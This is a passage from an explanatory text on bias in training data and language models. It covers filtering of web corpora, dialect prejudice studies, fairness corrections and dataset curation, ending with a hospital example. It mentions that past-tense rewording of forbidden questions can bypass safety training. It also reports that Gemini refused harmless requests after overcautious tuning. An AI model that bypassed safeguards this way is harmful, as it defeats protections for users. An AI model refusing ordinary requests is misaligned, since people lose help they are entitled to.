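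*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the smallest loss of accuracy for any allowed gap between groups. The method needs only each person's group and the probability that their true label is positive. A developer could use it to tell whether a fair model's inaccuracy comes from the data or from a poor training method. But if the probabilities come from a biased record, the method will measure accuracy against the assessors' opinions instead of the truth.

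### Collecting more labels from the same source

Developers who find a gap between groups often respond by collecting more data. Some use *active learning*, in which the model selects the examples people should label next. A fairness-aware version selects examples whose labels should both improve the model and reduce the gap. If the new labels have the same bias as the old ones, adding them can make things worse.

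Li and colleagues tested it on the Adult data, in which about a third of the men and a tenth of the women earn more than $50,000. To represent a target concept such as skill, they changed the labels of randomly chosen women to positive until women and men had the same rate of positive labels. They trained the model on the original labels, starting with ten and adding one at a time up to 200, and checked it against both the original and the changed labels.

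When scored against the original labels, the model was more accurate for women than for men, and the gap narrowed as the data grew, but when scored against the adjusted labels, it was less accurate for women, and the gap widened. A model that predicts low earnings for everybody shows why. It matches the original labels for roughly 90% of women and 67% of men, so it appears to serve women better. But it is wrong about every woman labeled as a high earner, and the adjusted labels include far more of these women.

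Several active learning methods use such gaps to decide which group needs help, and here they would have helped the men. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a test on 1,471 tweets labeled as offensive or not. To simulate a bad case, they gave each tweet the label of the annotator most biased against African American English. As the model received more of these labels, the gap appeared to close while the real gap grew.

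These results depend on which labels are treated as true. The adjusted Adult data are based on the assumptions that women and men are equally skilled and that the women with wrong labels are a random selection. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't use the recorded labels to check whether extra data have helped. A few hundred labels from a better source would be more useful than thousands from the old one, at least for finding the direction of the gap.

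### People missing from the data

Equal true positive rates can also be misleading when the data covers only some of the people the model will score. Blum and Stangl's result applies when qualified people are missing at random, but lenders and police officers choose who enters the data, and they may apply a looser standard to one group than to another.

Suppose 800 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, would repay a loan, and their credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the past, a lender approved those in A who scored above 10 and those in B who scored above 55, so its files contain 720 good borrowers from A and 360 from B. The lender now wants a fair rule and sets a cut-off for each group that would approve 80% of that group's past good borrowers. The cut-offs are 28 for A and 64 for B. Among all the applicants who would repay, the new rule approves 72% in A and 36% in B.

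Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call this remaining gap "residual unfairness". They prove that under certain conditions it harms the same group that the earlier decisions harmed. The basic condition is the one in the example, where the institution gave members of one group more benefit of the doubt, so its files contain weaker candidates from that group and only the strongest from the other.

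The researchers examined New York's stop-and-frisk program, under which police stopped and searched people in the street. Using records of these stops, they trained a model to predict whether someone suspected of having a weapon was innocent. They then adjusted the model so that, among the people police had stopped, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They also estimated what would happen if police used the model across the whole city.

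| | Innocent people wrongly targeted, among those stopped | Estimate for the whole city |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |

Kallus and Zhou made the estimate by giving more weight to stops of people whose race and precinct were rarer in the police data than in the city's population. The same weights can be used to correct the model as well as test it. But they require data on the wider population, and they work only if outcomes are missing at random, as defined earlier.

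In this case the researchers also had to assume that, within each race and precinct, the people police stopped resembled everyone else on the other features. Those features include the officer's reasons for suspicion, and most residents never give police a reason to suspect them. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the general problem does not depend on them.

Weighting would not work at all for the lender. Nobody in B with a score below 55 ever got a loan, so there are no examples to give more weight to. The lender would first have to approve some of these applicants, as with the random approvals described earlier.

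### Correcting the data but not the institution

One objection to all these methods is that they correct the data but leave the institution as it was. The college that reweights its old decisions still employs the assessors who made them. Next year they will again fail qualified people from B, and the developer will have to correct those labels too. A corrected model may even protect the assessors, because the college can cite equal admission rates as evidence that it has fixed the problem.

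Correcting the model does change what the institution does, because the model's decisions are part of it. If the college admits people using a corrected model, more qualified people from B get places immediately, even if the assessors haven't changed. Blum and Stangl add that a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy also has reason to make such a correction, because the biased model rejects good candidates. That may persuade institutions that have no interest in fairness. Estimating *f* also produces evidence about the assessors. A college that learns they failed 160 of B's 400 qualified applicants can hide applicants' names, retrain the assessors or replace them.

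The case for correcting decision data is strong when the institution's own judgements were wrong and the model makes the decision, but weak when the harm happens elsewhere. For example, reweighting loan records does not give savings to families in a district that lenders once shut out.

When an institution changes how it makes decisions, the correction its data needs also changes. If the college hides applicants' names and the assessors then pass all 400 qualified people from B, a developer who still divides by 0.6 will estimate that B has 667 qualified people. Someone therefore has to keep giving a sample of failed applicants the blind examination every year, even after the assessors have improved.

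## Text and images collected from the web

A college can re-examine the applicants its assessors failed because each one has a grade that may be wrong, but the text that trains a chatbot has no such grades. In *pretraining*, the long first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict each word of a passage from the words before it, so the words themselves serve as the labels. A model that associates nurses with women may accurately reflect its training text, in which case there is no wrong label to correct.

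The data are also too large to read. C4, a public collection of English web pages, contains about 156 billion words and punctuation marks, which would take one person almost 1,200 years to read at 250 a minute without stopping. Curators therefore rely on software to decide which pages to keep. Injustice can enter through those decisions, as well as through what people wrote and who had the chance to write it.

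### From web page to training data

Imagine a blog post by a Black woman in Atlanta about her cousin's marriage to another woman. She writes in African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, in which "they be arguing" means that they argue habitually. (Researchers also call it African American Vernacular English or African American Language.)

Many curators start from Common Crawl, which publishes regular snapshots of the web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a dataset built from the April 2019 snapshot. American servers hosted 51.3% of a sample of its pages. For every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, about 340 were hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide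 to the author's, since someone in Nigeria can publish on an American site.

Levendowski (2018), in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, argues that copyright pushes developers towards sources that are easy to get and legally safe, even when those sources are demonstrably biased. For example, anyone in the United States may freely copy books published there before 1931, and these books carry the racial and sexual attitudes of their time. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Models trained on it perform better than those trained on earlier collections of this kind. A blog post could be included only if its author had granted an open license.

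If the curator uses Common Crawl, the next step is to apply cleaning rules. C4's rules drop lines that lack final punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that language-detection software gives less than a 99% probability of being in English. Casual writing is more likely to break these rules. Many curators also use a *quality filter*, a model that scores pages by how closely they resemble text the curator considers good. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages shared on Reddit tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

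In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages in African American English and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters gave African American English lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, so using formal reference text this way does not always produce the bias.

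The researchers compared average scores, not the number of pages that would be lost. But a small difference in average scores can greatly change how many pages a strict filter keeps, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that one standard set of filters keeps only 13% of the data. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and pages in one dialect score 0.3 standard deviations lower on average than pages in another. A filter that keeps the top 13% of pages in the higher-scoring dialect will keep about 8% of pages in the other, or two fifths fewer.

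C4's curators also removed every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine. Dodge and colleagues used software that estimates a page's dialect to compare C4 with a version without this filter.

| Variety of English | Share of pages the blocklist removed | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
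| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |

Only 31% of the removed pages belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also read a sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. The list includes the word "sex", so the phrase "same-sex marriage" could be enough to remove the blog post.

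Blocklists explain only a small part of the shortage of African American English, though. Without C4's blocklist, the dialect would still have made up only 0.11% of the collection. Deas and colleagues found shares between 0.007% and 0.18% in the 12 collections they studied, and suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

All these figures are uncertain because the dialect software was trained on tweets. When three native speakers of African American English checked C4 pages that the software had assigned to the dialect, they found the dialect's features in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% figure may therefore partly reflect the removal of pages that were not in the dialect.

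The native speakers also judged that 51% of the pages with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. A model can therefore learn a distorted version of African American English from the small amount in its training data.

### Annotators and reward models

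Developers often train toxicity filters on examples that people have labeled as offensive or harmless, so the filters inherit bias in the labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on widely used sets of labeled tweets were up to twice as likely to mark a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when they were told the dialect. Better instructions can therefore remove some of the bias, perhaps because a word that is an insult from a stranger can be friendly within a group.

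Developers now use language models for much of this labeling. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models two versions of the same messages, one of them in African American English. Eighteen of the models were more likely to call that version toxic. Replacing human annotators with a model therefore doesn't solve the problem, and choosing a different model probably won't either.

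After pretraining, developers adjust a model's behaviour in *post-training*. A common method is to have people compare the model's answers, train a *reward model* to predict which answers they prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were 4% less accurate on average for text in African American English and often scored it lower than mainstream English, so post-training can disadvantage the dialect again.

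### What the text says about people

Text that remains in a dataset after filtering can also do harm. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". They found that 73.2% of these words were positive in the "Jewish" paragraphs, compared with 65.7% in the "Arab" paragraphs. A question-answering model pretrained on C4 also favored Jewish people over Arab people when it had to choose, for example, whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. This suggests that the model learned the bias from the text, but the researchers note that they did not establish a causal link.

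Image generators learn from pictures and the text that accompanies them online. The best-known public collections come from LAION, a German nonprofit. To build LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, it used an existing model called CLIP to keep only pairs in which the picture and text seemed to match. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found pornography, depictions of rape, and racist and ethnic slurs in the dataset. They also showed how the filter could favour stereotypes. For a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, CLIP rated a caption about a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit as a better match than one about an astronaut.

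The problem can get worse as a collection grows. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane and other researchers compared LAION-400M with a collection of two billion image-caption pairs and found that the rate of hateful captions was about 12% higher in the larger one. Their follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), tested how models trained on each collection classified portraits. Among the larger models, those trained on more data were 65% more likely to label a Black man a criminal and 69% more likely to label a Latino man one. Among the smaller models, those trained on more data were 20% and 47% less likely to do so, so the effect of extra data depends on the model.

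### Prejudice about dialect

The most influential evidence that language models absorb prejudice from such data comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The paper adapts a technique from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Like the paired tests of employers, the technique changes only one signal.

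The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard English. In one pair, "I be so happy when I wake up" becomes "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be" and measured how probable the model considered various next words, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". For each word they compared

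log [*P*(word | African American English) / *P*(word | standard English)].

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the African American English version and 1% after the other, the result is log 2, about 0.69. A positive value means the model associates the word more with African American English. The model's input never mentions race, and the two tweets mean the same thing. The researchers also tested unpaired tweets, because people who speak different dialects often write about different subjects, and got broadly similar results.

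The researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The words came from surveys that have asked Americans about ethnic stereotypes since 1933. The models' associations with African American English most closely matched the 1933 answers and were even more negative overall. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five strongest associations included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". But when the researchers asked the models directly about African Americans, the answers were much more favourable, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave entirely positive ones.

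The same prejudice affected the models' decisions. When matching people to 84 occupations, the models associated speakers of African American English less with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and more with jobs such as cook, guard and singer. In an imaginary trial with a single tweet as the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In another, they had to sentence murderers to life in prison or death, and chose death for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures show prejudice but don't predict how often a real system would act on it.

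The researchers used Appalachian English and text containing errors to test whether the stereotypes arise because models respond negatively to any nonstandard English. They concluded that this could not adequately explain the stereotypes. They also found that larger models processed African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

The researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5 to study the effect of that feedback. The table shows how favourable the models' five strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

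| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is large, but the change in the second is small enough to be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues think this is because developers know about open racism and train models to avoid it, whereas the usual feedback data contain no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. The evidence for the effect of feedback comes from only one pair of models, which may also differ in other ways.

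### Where the finding stands now

Newer models have mostly stopped favouring white names in hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real job advertisements, using 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap.

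Gao and colleagues think post-training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after post-training.

A model that appears fair in a simple test may still be biased in practice. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no bias in several leading models when the prompt was short and included an instruction not to discriminate. When they added details such as the company's name and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 points, consistently in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning for these decisions sounded neutral, so reading it would not have exposed the bias.

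The direction of bias can also depend on the question. In Gao and colleagues' test, no newer model significantly favoured men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and all five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a smaller test with identical adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the model played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it played a senior expert. Differences by race were less consistent.

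Prejudice about dialect has persisted. In early 2026, Törnberg asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no questions about short texts. On average, the rate at which they called someone hireable was 3 percentage points higher with a Black name than with a white name, but 31 points lower when the text was in African American English rather than standard English. The dialect also lowered the rate for "professional" by 77 points and for "educated" by 69. All 19 models shifted in the same direction on each of these measures.

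The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Törnberg used only 35 pairs of texts for the dialect test and added dialect features systematically, so the texts may contain more of them than most people would put in a job application. Hofmann and colleagues found that more features produce stronger stereotypes. The direction of the effects is harder to dispute because it was so consistent. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to check, such as the kind found by swapping "Emily" for "Lakisha". Fewer people think to test for bias by rewriting the whole text in another dialect.

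In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. The models rated the tweets in African American English worse on most traits, and the difference usually grew when they rated both tweets in a pair together, as they might when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about half. Some other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase.

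Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, which they see as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues asked models what African Americans are like, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labeled a tweet with its dialect and asked about the tweet. A model could have learned to praise a group when someone names it and still judge its members' writing harshly.

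Models also tend to switch back to standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models all assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation, even after a passage in African American English. On a multiple-choice version, Phi-4 chose standard English 60% of the time after such a passage, but Gemma-3 chose African American English 63% of the time, so the bias is not inevitable, at least in this task.

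### Changing the data

C4's blocklist shows how poorly removing bad text can work as a correction. It modestly reduced the share of stereotyped pages, but it also removed a large share of the pages in African American English. Native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study judged that 24.5% of the remaining pages in the dialect reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a model to produce. These percentages are rough because the speakers seldom agreed on which pages to count. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web data at all.

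Curators could loosen their filters instead. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to low-quality text, so keeping more of it may hurt performance less than curators fear, though looser filters would also let in more abuse.

Another option is to rebalance the sources. The gap in positive words between "Jewish" and "Arab" was 7.5 points in C4 as a whole, 4.5 points in its New York Times articles, and zero in its Al Jazeera articles. Adding more text from sources with a small gap would shrink the overall gap. Dodge and colleagues warn that it would be very hard to control many biases at once this way, because a source that is balanced on one may be skewed on another.

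Curators can also rewrite text. In a 2023 experiment on the Pythia family of models, researchers changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last part of the training data, and the resulting models showed less gender stereotyping on standard tests. The change also introduces errors, because text about a particular man now describes a woman. These errors matter for history, though they may not for a lesson in grammar.

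Some curators start with carefully chosen sources. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a mainly Dutch collection that excludes Reddit and unfiltered Common Crawl in the hope of reducing harmful bias. However, careful selection can make underrepresentation worse. Of the collections Deas and colleagues measured, FineWeb-Edu, which consists of educational web pages, had the lowest share of African American English, at 0.0009%.

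Adding more of the dialect would address this directly. Transcripts of conversations would be a good source, and most of the filters Deas and colleagues tested favored them over tweets and song lyrics, but few exist online. Collecting private speech without the speakers' consent would put their privacy at risk. Models should understand the dialect but don't need to imitate it. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models attempting the dialect underuse its grammar and repeat stereotypes in a cheerful tone.

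### Changing the model

Changing a finished model is much cheaper than pretraining a new one. The cheapest method is to instruct the model not to discriminate, but this failed in Karvonen and Marks's realistic hiring tests.

Kondapally and colleagues further trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the African American English version of each tweet the same rating it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the two versions' ratings shrank for about half of the 12 traits and grew for others. When it rated both versions together, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, including intelligence and politeness. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved in the separate ratings, so a developer should not rely on the method for any particular trait.

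Karvonen and Marks edited the model's internal representations and got better results. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on invented cases that signal different races, and average the points for each group.
2. Find the direction that leads from one group's average to the other's.
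3. Calculate the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model processes a real résumé, move its point to that midpoint along the same direction and leave everything else alone.

If **v** is the original point, **u** the direction (with length 1) and *b* the midpoint, the new point is

**v** + (*b* − **v**·**u**)**u**.

For example, if white applicants average 2 along this direction and Black applicants average 6, the method gives everyone a 4. The researchers do the same for sex.

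In the realistic hiring tests, this usually reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5 points. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which deleting names would not have hidden. On a general knowledge test, Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B lost less than half a point, and Gemma-3 lost between 1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who rents a commercial model cannot use it. It also removes information that some tasks need, such as a patient's sex when a doctor asks about a pregnancy.

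### Gemini and the German soldiers

Correcting an image generator's outputs without considering what the user asked for can go wrong. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), when OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but didn't change the model's associations.

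In February 2024 users found that Google's Gemini took such a correction much further. Asked for German soldiers in 1943, it produced pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It also showed America's founding fathers as people of several races. On 22 February Google apologised and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to account for cases where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google began to restore pictures of people that August.

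The correction was reasonable for some prompts. Someone who asks for "a doctor" has not specified a sex or race, so the developer has to choose what mix of people to show. The developer could match the current workforce or show an equal mix, and no fact about the doctor in the picture makes either choice correct. A request for the men who signed the American Constitution is different because there is a historical record of who they were. Showing a racially mixed group misstates who was there and hides the exclusion of everyone else, so a correction meant to counter past injustice can erase the evidence of it.

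Google could have avoided the worst errors by applying the correction only when a prompt left the people's identity open. Identifying such prompts takes judgement, because "a Victorian doctor" leaves more open than "the signers" does. Britain had a few women doctors by the end of the period, so a picture of one would be unusual but not false.

### Repairing bias during or after training

Biderman and colleagues argue that AI researchers rely too much on repairing finished models. They want researchers to study how a bias develops during training, so that developers can predict it, intervene before training ends, and eventually design training that avoids it. Developers can already use small models to estimate how well a large one will predict text, but they have no comparable method for bias.

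Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should show women in each profession in proportion to their actual share of it. Matching the training pictures to that share is not enough, because models can exaggerate patterns in their data. If 40% of the training pictures of doctors show women, the model might draw women only 25% of the time. They say no one has a training method that reliably hits the target.

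They also cite evidence that biases from pretraining persist through later training, and that developers' safety training is brittle. Further training on harmless data can undo it, and asking a forbidden question in the past tense can bypass it. The audits of names and dialect fit this argument. Post-training seems to have changed how models treat Black names, in some cases too much, but left their treatment of African American English largely unchanged.

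But the same audits support post-training. If Gao and colleagues are right about the cause, post-training removed, within about a year, a bias against Black names that pretraining alone would have left in place. It may have failed on dialect only because developers have not tried hard enough. Hofmann and colleagues note that the usual feedback data contain no examples about dialect, so we cannot judge from their results how well such examples would work. Kondapally and colleagues' attempt had mixed results, but they used only one small model and one way of setting the targets.

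Biderman and colleagues accept that developers often need quick repairs, and they want research on training to supplement them. A company already using a biased model can't wait for a theory of training, and most organisations that use language models did not pretrain them and could not afford to. Repairs after training are also easier to reverse. Google could stop Gemini from generating pictures of people within a day, whereas correcting a mistake in pretraining data may require training a new model.

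Studying training is most useful where nobody yet knows what causes a bias. Filters remove African American English, and models judge its speakers harshly, but none of these studies shows how much the filtering contributes to the harsh judgments. Researchers could find out by pretraining two small models on C4, one with the blocklist applied and one without, and running Hofmann and colleagues' test on each at regular intervals during training. If the models were equally prejudiced, restoring the missing pages would still help them understand the dialect, but the prejudice would need a different remedy.

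## What care to take when collecting data

Many corrections to a finished dataset depend on facts that nobody recorded, such as how often assessors failed qualified people. People planning a dataset can record these facts, which is usually easier than estimating them later. The *curator*, who assembles and maintains the dataset, shares this work with the *developer*, who trains a model on it.

Suppose a hospital with 50,000 patients can afford extra nursing visits for 500 of them. It plans to build a dataset from its records and have a software company train a model to choose the 500. The hospital is the curator and the company is the developer. Between them they face eight decisions, roughly in the order below.

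### State the target concept and who could be harmed

*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) compares machine learning with archives and libraries, which have collected records about people for much longer. An archive usually starts with a mission statement that sets out what it will collect and why, and its staff then look for material that fits. Machine-learning researchers more often start with whatever data is easy to get. The paper's case study is WebText, the dataset OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-2. WebText consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted for, so people who knew nothing of the project determined what the model was trained on.

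The hospital first plans to find "high-risk patients". That could mean patients who will cost the most, patients who are likely to die, or patients whom a nurse could keep out of hospital, and these are often different people. The hospital settles on patients who are likely to get seriously worse within a year in ways that nurses could prevent. Nobody can observe this risk directly, but once the hospital has written the definition down, it can rule out billing totals as the label.

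The hospital also lists who would suffer from a wrong label. A sick patient labeled healthy may lose her place and end up in the emergency room, while a healthy patient labeled sick gets visits he doesn't need and takes someone else's place.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents 29 recommendations from an international project, STANDING Together, with 18 for curators and 11 for people who use the data. The project recommends naming the groups at risk before testing begins, and suggests finding them through published research, specialists and people with relevant experience. A developer who names the groups only after seeing the results can choose which gaps to report. Developers should still look for unexpected gaps afterwards, and say which groups they had not named in advance.

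More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the recommendations, and 194 voted in the first round. The process measured how much participants agreed, but it did not test whether datasets built this way lead to fairer models.

### Find out who made the existing record

Archivists keep a record of how they decided what to preserve, and Jo and Gebru want dataset curators to do the same. For health data, Alderman and colleagues ask curators to describe the setting where the data originated, including how the health system is funded and who can use it. If a dataset reuses data from an older one, curators should describe the original setting.

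The hospital interviews the people who enter its data and learns three things:

- Billing staff add diagnosis codes so that insurers will pay, and they take less care over codes that don't affect payment.
- The laboratory changed its kidney equation in 2021, so older results contain a multiplier for race.
- Receptionists at one clinic guessed patients' ethnicity instead of asking.

A developer might have spotted the change in kidney results but could not have learned about the receptionists from the data. Alderman and colleagues want curators to disclose a limitation even when unsure whether it matters. They also want curators to point out labels with a high risk of bias, such as health costs used to stand for need.

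The interviews take a few weeks of staff time. Some of the history will be impossible to recover, as the Dutch regulator found when it investigated the childcare benefits model. The hospital should say that this history is missing, because a developer may otherwise assume there was nothing to report.

### Decide whom to include, and check their labels first

People from the south of the city make up 15% of the population the hospital serves but only 6% of its records. Importing 3,000 records from a clinic in the south would raise that share, but it could make the bias worse if the records are wrongly labelled. Ceccon and colleagues found that wrong labels can do more harm than leaving people out of the data, and in Li and colleagues' tests, adding more wrongly labelled records widened the real gap.

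The hospital therefore has nurses examine 200 randomly chosen patients from each part of the city, whatever their records say.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Patients examined | 200 | 200 |
| High need on examination | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, already recorded as high need | 32 | 20 |

The records miss 20% of high-need patients in the north and 50% in the south, though the sample is small and the true southern figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. If the clinic's records are as poor as the south's and a fifth of its patients have high need, the 3,000 records would include 600 high-need patients, 300 of them labeled as healthy. The hospital would do better to examine more southern patients and import the clinic's records only once it can relabel them. In the meantime, it can test the model on the 200 southern patients it has already examined.

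Examining a patient costs far more than copying a record. At $100 each, the 400 examinations cost $40,000. They also miss people who have never come to the hospital. To include them, the hospital would have to sample the city's residents instead of its own patients. Alderman and colleagues ask curators to name missing groups and explain their absence. For example, people who have trouble walking may be missing from a drug trial because they couldn't attend the first appointment.

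### Decide whether to record group membership

The hospital can't compare the model's errors across ethnic groups unless it knows patients' ethnicity. But anyone who obtains that information can use it to find the members of a group. Jo and Gebru warn that labeling people by group can be dangerous. Alderman and colleagues point out that in some countries, data about someone's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution. They recommend including relevant characteristics for each person unless this would put people at risk, in which case the curator should publish only totals. Totals show how many people from each group are in the dataset, but a developer can't use them to compare a model's errors between groups.

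The hospital has to weigh this separately for each characteristic. It asks patients for their ethnicity, keeps the answers in a separate file, and lets only its auditors link them to the model's predictions. It also reports how many patients declined to answer or chose "other", since a small group can go uncounted if its members give those responses.

Suppose a health service decides not to record patients' immigration status, because the authorities could demand the list. It then can't test whether its model predicts poorly for undocumented migrants. A charity that these migrants trust could survey their health anonymously. The survey would show whether their needs are greater than the records suggest, but not which of the model's predictions are wrong.

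### Choose labelers and keep their disagreements

The hospital can't afford to examine everyone, so for most patients nurses will read the file and judge how much care the patient needs. Curators often have several people label each example and take the majority view, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. This works for random mistakes, but *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a majority vote can amplify a bias the labelers share.

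For example, take borderline patients who are equally ill in the north and the south. Suppose each nurse, judging independently, would call 60% of the northern patients and 40% of the southern ones high-need. With one nurse, the gap is 20 percentage points. With three, the chance that at least two call a northern patient high-need is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%,

compared with 35.2% for a southern patient, so the gap grows to about 30 points. With eleven nurses it would be 51.

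More labelers help if enough of them are reliable for both groups. Singer and colleagues prove that, as labelers are added, the gap between the groups in the majority's labels approaches the gap in the true labels. If the reliable labelers are right 75% of the time and the others might always be wrong, more than two thirds of the labelers must be reliable. They also give an algorithm that forces the gap below a chosen limit, which is appropriate only if the groups should have similar rates.

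The hospital removes names, addresses and ethnicity from the files before the nurses read them, though other details may still reveal them. It recruits nurses from both parts of the city and keeps each nurse's vote as well as the majority label. If it later finds that one nurse consistently underrates southern patients, it can recalculate the labels without that nurse's votes. Having three nurses read each file costs three times as much as having one, so the hospital might use three only for a sample and for difficult cases.

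### Obtain consent and give communities a say

The hospital's patients gave their information to get treatment, and many don't expect a company to train a model on it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) says curators should record what people were told, whether they agreed and whether they can withdraw their consent.

Asking for consent can change who is in the data. If 90% of northern patients and 60% of southern patients agree, the south becomes even more underrepresented. The southern patients who refuse may also be the ones who distrust the hospital and have gone without care. These gaps are a reason to find out why patients refuse, and perhaps to offer stronger safeguards, but not to stop asking for consent.

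Individual consent also leaves out the interests of the group. One person's genetic data, for example, reveals something about relatives who never agreed to share theirs. The CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) address this problem. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have authority over its use. The people who use the data should be accountable to them and put their rights and wellbeing first at every stage. Alderman and colleagues cite CARE as one way to respect a community's control over its data. They also mention the FAIR principles, which aim to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, but a curator could follow FAIR and still share data that a community wanted to keep private.

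Jo and Gebru recommend learning from community archives, where the people described in the records help decide what to collect and who may see it. The hospital could set up a paid panel of patients, including southerners, that can refuse particular uses of the data. It should do this before signing a contract with the developer, because afterwards the panel could do little more than comment. A panel takes time and may turn down uses that would earn the hospital money. Its members may also disagree, and a few patients can't speak for a whole district.

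### Consent in practice: Sony's image dataset

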